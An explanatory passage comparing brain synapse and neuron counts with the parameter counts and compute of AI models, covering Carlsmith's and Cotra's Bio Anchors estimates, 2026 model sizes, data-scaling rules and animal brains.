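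Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured this complexity by finding how large an artificial network must be to imitate one neuron. They used a detailed computer simulation of a cell from a rat's cortex, with 1,278 inputs. They fed it random spikes and trained networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when it would fire. They had first tried the method on a neuron that only adds up its inputs, which a network with one hidden unit imitated almost perfectly. The rat neuron needed a network with seven layers of 128 units, which scored 0.991 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. According to Carlsmith, a single layer of 128 units was enough when they removed the NMDA receptors. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a news item from the team's research centre, gives the result as 600 to 900 artificial neurons for one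 real one.

The seven-layer network has about 10 million parameters, or nearly 8,000 for each of the neuron's inputs. Carlsmith worked out that running it takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Simulating 10^11 neurons this way would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times his central estimate.

He did not give the result much weight, partly because he suspected, correctly, that a smaller network could do the same job. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model with about 20 internal values that fade at different speeds, much as a neuron's electrical state does. It passed the same accuracy threshold with 53,000 parameters. A second version, which first adds up neighbouring inputs as a branch of a dendrite would, needed only 8,000, or about six per input. Most of the 10 million parameters therefore reflected a poor choice of network.

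The amount of arithmetic is still high, because this model updates every millisecond whether or not a spike arrives. If it uses each of its 8,000 parameters once per update, one neuron takes about 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s. The 16 billion neurons of the human cortex would take 2.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, somewhat above the top of Carlsmith's range. Someone may find an even smaller model, but human neurons seem to be harder to imitate than rat ones. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of the same size predict simulated human cells less accurately than simulated rat cells, and attributes this to larger dendrites and a sharper NMDA response.

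Carlsmith had other reasons to expect simple models to be enough. One is that the computation needed to imitate a system is a poor guide to what the system can do. Predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, even though a hurricane cannot do a supercomputer's work. Another is that the branching shape of dendrites limits how much computation they can add. Suppose an addition takes one FLOP and a nonlinear step, such as applying a threshold, takes ten. A neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one threshold then takes 1,010 FLOPs per update. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own threshold, raises the total to 1,120. A tree cannot have more branching points than inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

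Carlsmith points out a gap in this argument. The two neurons it compares both update at every time step, whereas his estimate for synapses counts only spikes. If 1,000 inputs each spike once per second, they need an average of one addition per millisecond. A hundred branches that each apply a threshold every millisecond would need 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond.

The chemistry inside a synapse could also add to the computation it performs. In some theories, each synapse has several variables that change at different speeds, so that new learning does not wipe out old. Carlsmith estimates, though he is very uncertain, that this would take 2 to 30 times as much computation as a synapse with a single strength. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist he consulted, suggested that learning may also adjust a neuron's ion channels, the pores that carry its electrical currents, which greatly outnumber synapses.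 Carlsmith responds that much of this chemistry takes seconds or longer, so a computer could update it rarely. That would reduce the FLOP/s needed but not the number of parameters, because the computer would still have to store each slow variable.

For a large cortical neuron, the evidence favours more than one parameter per synapse, and the best measurement so far is nearer to ten than to ten thousand. Nobody knows how much of that complexity the brain uses. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) addresses this more directly, using whole networks built from the model neurons that Spieler and colleagues designed. Each neuron can be made more complex while the number of neurons and synapses stays fixed. The paper reports that the benefit of matching a neuron's inputs to the layout of the senses depends on how complex the neuron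 is.

### Cotra's parameter estimate

Carlsmith wrote his report to supply a number for his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who was forecasting when companies could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report usually known as Bio Anchors, put the likely size of such a model at about 3 × 10^14 parameters. That is close to the number of synapses in the brain, and it is easy to assume that she copied it. In fact she derived it from computation:

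1. She starts with 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, the time in which a model handles as much data as a person does in one second. This is ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for the limitations of the network designs of 2020.
2. Each time a typical network runs from input to output, which engineers call a forward pass, it performs 1 to 100 FLOPs per parameter.
3. A model working at human speed would need 0.1 to 10 passes per second.
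4. Multiplying these two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOPs per parameter per second. Dividing 10^16 by that gives 10^13 to 10^17 parameters.
5. The middle of this range is 10^15. Cotra expected developers to aim for fewer parameters, since smaller models need less training data, so she divided 10^16 by about 30 instead of 10. That gives 3 × 10^14.

She offers three arguments for the number of passes per second. People speak about 2.5 words per second and read about four, so a model that handles one token per pass would need a few passes per second. Human reaction times of 100 to 250 milliseconds suggest 4 to 10 passes per second. The third argument treats parameters as the counterparts of synapses. A synapse receives a spike 0.1 to 2 times per second, so a model might use each parameter about as often.

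Synapses therefore enter the calculation twice, through Carlsmith's FLOP/s and through this firing rate. Cotra also notes that her result is slightly below the brain's synapse count, but this is not independent confirmation, because the result is calculated from a synapse count. With the middle values of Carlsmith's ranges, her figure is 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, times 0.32 spikes per second, times 10 FLOPs per spike, times 10 for the limitations of current networks, divided by 32, and the factors after the synapse count multiply to one. Other reasonable choices would have changed the answer by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

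The parameter count matters because larger models need more training data. Cotra's formula is:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. The model must learn from K × P^α examples, where K and α are constants she estimated from theory and from experiments with existing networks. H is the horizon, the number of subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for learning to run a company.

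An error in the synapse count would affect both F and P. If the true count were ten times lower, F and P both fell tenfold, and the number of training examples scaled roughly in proportion to parameters, the training estimate would fall about a hundredfold. The uncertainty in H is much larger, since Cotra considers values from one second to 32 years, a factor of a billion. Her median estimates are 10^31 FLOP for short horizons, 3 × 10^34 for medium ones and 10^38 for long ones.

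### The genome anchor

Cotra also tried a much smaller parameter count, based on the genome. Human DNA has about three billion base pairs with four possible values each, or 750 million bytes. Her genome anchor assumes one parameter per byte, which gives 7.5 × 10^8 parameters. The reasoning is that evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into brains, rather than through all possible brains synapse by synapse, and AI researchers might be able to do something similar.

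This model has 400,000 times fewer parameters than the one whose size is based on computation, but Cotra assumes it performs the same 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. Her median estimate of the computation needed to train it is about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, some 30,000 times less than her long-horizon estimate, even though she assumes a slightly longer horizon for it.

She was sceptical of it because each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per step, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks, and nobody knew how to design such a model. She also tested it against the mouse, whose genome is about as large as a human's but whose brain is far smaller and needs far less computation. If genome size set the cost of training, someone should have been able to train a mouse-sized model for about $2.25 million that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person, but by 2020 nobody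 had.

Cotra gave the genome anchor 10% of the weight in her forecast and the three estimates that use 3 × 10^14 parameters a combined 65%, according to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Most of the rest went to the chance that every estimate was too low and to two estimates with no parameter count, which are based on the computation in a human childhood and in all of evolution. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

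### Do brain quantities tell us anything about AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. For example, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw that much power.

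One of Carlsmith's own examples supports him. Someone who did not understand a V100, a graphics chip used for AI, might count its 20 billion transistors and assume that each performs one FLOP per clock tick, or a billion per second. That would give 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 200,000 times the chip's actual capacity of about 10^14 FLOP/s. Counting synapses without knowing what they do could overestimate the brain's computing power in the same way.

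The usual reply is that the brain gives a rough upper limit on the computing power AI needs. Epoch AI describes training one enormous model as an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI, so the date when it becomes affordable is a soft upper bound on when such AI arrives. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended Bio Anchors against Yudkowsky on similar grounds. This reply works reasonably well for Carlsmith, who claimed only that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough. It is a weaker defense of Cotra's 3 × 10^14 parameters, which she meant as a central guess. Her derivation does not rule out a much smaller model being enough.

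In a 2022 update, Cotra herself moved her median to an earlier date, about 2040, partly because she had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough. That changes H, which had always mattered more than the parameter count.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s per human-like mind to estimate how many AI minds the world's computers could run. The paper cautions that brains do not do arithmetic on decimal numbers and that any conversion to FLOP/s is approximate. If the figure is ten times too high, the same computers could run ten times as many minds.

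## Trained models compared with human and animal brains

Carlsmith and Cotra estimated the size of machines that nobody had built. Developers have since trained very large models and published the sizes of some, so researchers can now compare working systems with the brain.

### The largest models of 2026

Most of the largest models are mixtures of experts. These models contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. A model's total parameter count includes every expert, while its active count includes only the parameters that one token passes through.

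Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Each of its expert layers uses 16 of 896 experts per token, so 104 billion parameters are active at a time, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* documentation. It was the largest open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) when it came out in July 2026, as *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) notes. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, is K3 with further training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

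The table compares K3 with two smaller open models, using Tang's figure of 1.64 × 10^14 synapses in the neocortex. The figures for Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, come from *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026), and those for K3's predecessor come from *Kimi K2* (2025).

| Model | Total parameters | Synapses per parameter | Active parameters | Synapses per active parameter |
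|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 59 | 104 billion | 1,600 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 164 | 49 billion | 3,300 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 164 | 32 billion | 5,100 |

The last column exaggerates the gap, because the brain doesn't use all its synapses at once either. At Carlsmith's rates of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, at most 2.5% to 25% of synapses receive a spike in the quarter of a second it takes to read a word. That is 4 to 41 trillion synapses, or 40 to 400 for each of K3's active parameters.

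OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the sizes of their main models. Elon Musk's xAI has disclosed some, including 1.5 trillion parameters for Grok V9-Medium, according to Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026). In April 2026 Musk said that models with 6 and 10 trillion parameters were in training, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A 10-trillion-parameter model would have one parameter for every 16 synapses in the human neocortex.

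For the other companies there are only outside estimates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* infers a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall. Its author, Bojie Li, put together 1,400 questions, which range from common knowledge to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Among 93 open models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 16 percentage points. Li used that relationship to convert the scores of closed models into sizes:

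| Model | Estimated parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |

Even these wide ranges may be too narrow. Only two of the open models had more than a trillion parameters, and an earlier version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion. Li's method also underestimates models that often decline to answer, such as Claude Opus 4.8. It gives that model 236 billion parameters, while an online analysis based on prices and hardware guessed about 3 trillion. Still, the highest upper limit in Li's results, 17 trillion for GPT-5.5 Pro, is about a tenth of the number of synapses in the neocortex.

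### Why do models do so much with so few connections?

In a 2023 interview with MIT Technology Review, neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested that GPT-4 might have "a much better learning algorithm than us". He said the brain has about 100 trillion connections and language models had at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 had hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. GPT-4's learning algorithm, backpropagation, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the network's error, then adjusts all the weights together.

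Storage capacity and training data can explain why models know more than people, without a better learning algorithm. At the 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a trillion parameters could hold over 3,000 times the 10^9 bits that Landauer thought people remember. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, over a thousand times what a person could read in a lifetime. Hinton's comparison is good evidence that a network can store a great many facts with few connections, but much weaker evidence about how much a network learns from each example, where people seem to do better.

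*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, treats the same gap as a puzzle about brains. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has roughly a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses. If each synapse is worth many parameters, as some neuroscience suggests, the true fraction could be 1/100,000 or less. It should then be possible to name 99,999 other things a brain does that each need a whole GPT-3, but Gwern doubts that anyone can. If the fraction is closer to 1/1,000, the brain seems to waste most of its connections.

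There is some independent evidence that brains have more connections than they need. People can lose half of their brain in early childhood and still develop surprisingly well, and chimpanzees, whose brains are less than a third the size of a human's, sometimes compete with people on tests of ingenuity. Gwern's explanation is that the extra connections let a brain find general rules from little experience, but it remembers few details as a result. On this view, Hinton's comparison favours the models because it measures memory, which is what they are best at.

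The relation between size and ability isn't fixed even among artificial networks. Li found that new models recall no more obscure facts than older models of the same size. However, models of a given size have improved by about two percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Moonshot AI raised K3's score on the company's own test of long programming tasks from 56% to 61% by training the model further, without making it larger. It therefore makes some sense to ask how many parameters it takes to store a given set of facts. But the number needed for a given level of reasoning keeps falling as training improves, so no parameter count corresponds to human level.

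Li's results also support using total rather than active parameters as the count for a mixture of experts. Total parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual recall among such models, while active parameters explained only 41%. This makes sense if the facts are spread across all the experts, including those a given token doesn't use.

### Counting only the language areas

Part of the gap might come from comparing a language model with a whole brain, most of which does things other than process language. A back-of-the-envelope estimate from 2022 counts the language areas separately. It puts the whole brain at 10 to 30 trillion "effective parameters", with 400 to 700 billion of them in the language areas.

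The estimate starts with 16 billion neurons in the cortex and assumes 1,000 synapses per neuron, for a total of 16 trillion synapses. Other regions outside the cerebellum bring the number of neurons to about 20 billion, and the cerebellum adds at most a trillion parameters. For language, the estimate includes Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which cover three of the roughly 50 areas on a standard map of the cortex, or 6%. Six percent of 16 billion neurons is nearly a billion, but the estimate uses 400 to 700 million, perhaps because 6% seemed a little high.

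Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models in 2022, had 540 billion parameters. According to one analysis, language models were already near human level, and a parameter was worth the same as a synapse to within a factor of ten.

That match depends on the figure of 1,000 synapses per neuron, the bottom of the range that reference works give. Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 in the neocortex, which would raise the total for the language areas to between 2.8 and 4.9 trillion. The estimate's count of 16 billion neurons goes with a higher figure of about 10,000 synapses per neuron, which gives 4 to 7 trillion synapses for the language areas and 160 trillion for the cortex. At that figure, the language areas have 7 to 13 times as many synapses as PaLM had parameters. GPT-5.5 may be about the right size to match them, but it also writes software and solves science problems, for which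 people use much more of the brain than Broca's and Wernicke's areas.

Even by the estimate's own figures, models for the other senses have far fewer parameters than the corresponding brain regions. It puts the auditory cortex at 700 billion to 1 trillion parameters, while Whisper, an OpenAI model that transcribes speech nearly as well as people do, has fewer than 2 billion. It puts the visual cortex at 3 to 5 trillion, while the image models of 2022 had at most 12 billion. The author suggests that the networks may be more efficient, or that the brain may have a harder job, such as interpreting continuous video. Hearing involves more than transcription, so both explanations could be true.

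### How much data would a brain-sized network need?

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. They found that model size and training text should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed a model four times its size that had used about as much computation on much less text.

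In 2024, Epoch AI found errors in one of the paper's formulas, but its corrected version still gave a ratio close to 20 tokens per parameter. Developers moved away from the rule because it minimizes only the cost of training. A company also pays every time someone uses the model, so it can save money by training a smaller model for longer. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. For mixture-of-experts models, the ratio also depends on which parameters are counted. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 tokens per total parameter, but 484 per active one.

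The 2022 rule gives an unrealistic result when applied to the brain. A network with 1.64 × 10^14 parameters would need 3.3 × 10^15 training tokens. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 80 years without sleeping would read about 10^10 words, roughly 1/300,000 of that amount. Under the same rule, 10^10 tokens would suit a network of 500 million parameters, far fewer than the number of synapses in a mouse's brain.

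People also learn by seeing and hearing, however. In 2006, Koch and colleagues estimated from recordings of guinea pig retinas that a human eye sends the brain about 10^7 bits per second. Over 80 years of 16-hour days, that comes to 1.7 × 10^16 bits. How many tokens this equals depends on the exchange rate:

- Picking one token from K3's vocabulary of 160,000 takes about 17 bits. At that rate, a lifetime of vision is worth 10^15 tokens, a third of what the rule requires.
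- Most tokens are partly predictable, so a token of English text carries only four or five bits of new information. At 4.5 bits, vision is worth 3.7 × 10^15 tokens, slightly more than the rule requires.

The shortage almost disappears only because this calculation counts every bit from the eye as new. Gwern objects that the raw rate is meaningless, since most of what people see is predictable from what they saw a moment before. Estimates of an image's content usually range from a few hundred to a few thousand tokens. If people saw a completely new image every second, at 1,000 tokens each, a lifetime of vision would be worth 1.7 × 10^12 tokens, and the brain would again be short of data by a factor of 2,000. People born blind miss most of this input, yet they often reason normally. This is a strong argument that vision isn't the main source of general intelligence, though many synapses may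 still be used mainly for vision.

The rule itself may not apply. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to text models with up to 16 billion parameters, and the neocortex has 10,000 times as many synapses. It also answers a question about budgets, which the formula behind it makes clear:

Error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, E is the part of the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. A developer with limited computation can choose a smaller N to allow a larger D, but a child can't get more experience by having fewer synapses. With D fixed, adding parameters always reduces the error, but by less and less. Using Epoch AI's corrected value of α, about 0.35, growing from the 500 million parameters that suit 10^10 tokens to 100 billion would remove 84% of the error due to limited size, and growing to 164 trillion would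 remove 99%. A brain-sized network would therefore need a very large amount of computation to learn from one lifetime of reading, but the formula gives no reason to think it would fail.

Gwern goes further and argues that enormous networks trained on very little data would generalize better than today's models. Gwern proposes training a network of more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, on around 100 million words of varied and carefully filtered text. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, would repeatedly rise and fall. The high rates are meant to knock the network out of solutions that merely memorize the text, so that it can settle into better ones when the rate falls.

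The main evidence for this is grokking, an effect seen in small networks that learn arithmetic. Such a network first memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones, but with much more training it sometimes switches to a general method and gets the new ones right. The 100 trillion figure comes from a rough argument that networks need to be about a hundred times larger than usual to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that fool a network but not a person. GPT-4 had perhaps a trillion parameters, and a hundred times that is 100 trillion, which happens to be close to the brain's synapse count.

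If this is right, people generalize well because their brains have many synapses relative to their experience. But grokking on toy problems is very different from learning language, and Gwern calls the proposal speculative and knows of almost no research on language models above 10 trillion parameters. As a cheaper test, the essay suggests checking whether the method teaches a small model to solve even the hardest arithmetic problems reliably. Some recent work on learning from limited text is consistent with the proposal, using larger models, repeated passes over the data and strong penalties on memorizing.

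### Animals

Animal brains offer more points of comparison, and some of them are smaller than present-day models.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | 54.5 million |
| Honeybee | 960,000 | about 10^9 |
| Mouse | 71 million | about 2 × 10^11 |

The fly figures are the most reliable, because Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped a whole adult brain with an electron microscope in 2024. The bee's neuron count comes from a 2001 review by Menzel and Giurfa. Its synapse count is a common round number, and at the fly's average of about 390 synapses per neuron, the bee would have closer to 4 × 10^8. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted the mouse's neurons in 2006 with the isotropic fractionator. The mouse synapse figure is the density Bae and colleagues found in visual cortex, multiplied by a brain volume of about 400 cubic millimetres. The popular figure of 10^12 would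 require more than four times that density.

In their 2016 textbook *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville reported that some artificial networks were already close to cats in connections per neuron, but that even the largest had fewer neurons than a frog's nervous system. They expected networks to reach the human number of neurons no earlier than the 2050s.

Kimi K3 is close to a rat brain in its number of units but close to the human cortex in its connections per unit. Its 92 expert layers each have 896 experts with 3,072 units apiece, or about 250 million units in all, slightly more than the 200 million neurons in a rat's brain. Each unit has about 10,700 weights, about the same as the number of synapses on a human cortical neuron. In total, K3 has about 14 times as many connections as a mouse brain.

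These rankings don't predict what the systems can do. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, is close to a mouse in number of connections, but it can write an essay. Its training did not prepare it to find food, escape from a cat or raise young, as a mouse can. K3 scores 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, and the tests in its documentation cover programming, office work and images, but not controlling a body.

A fairer comparison tests an animal and a network on the same task. Cotra did this with bees in Bio Anchors, matching them to networks by computing power instead of by neurons. Experimenters can use sugar water to train a bee to tell pictures apart, so its performance can be compared with an image classifier's. This tests only one skill, though. A bee also uses its brain to fly, navigate and tell other bees where to find flowers, and the fraction of its neurons used to tell pictures apart is unknown.

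Neuron counts are not a reliable way to rank animals by intelligence either. In 2014, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. Almost 98% of them were in the cerebellum, and the elephant's cortex had about a third as many neurons as a person's.
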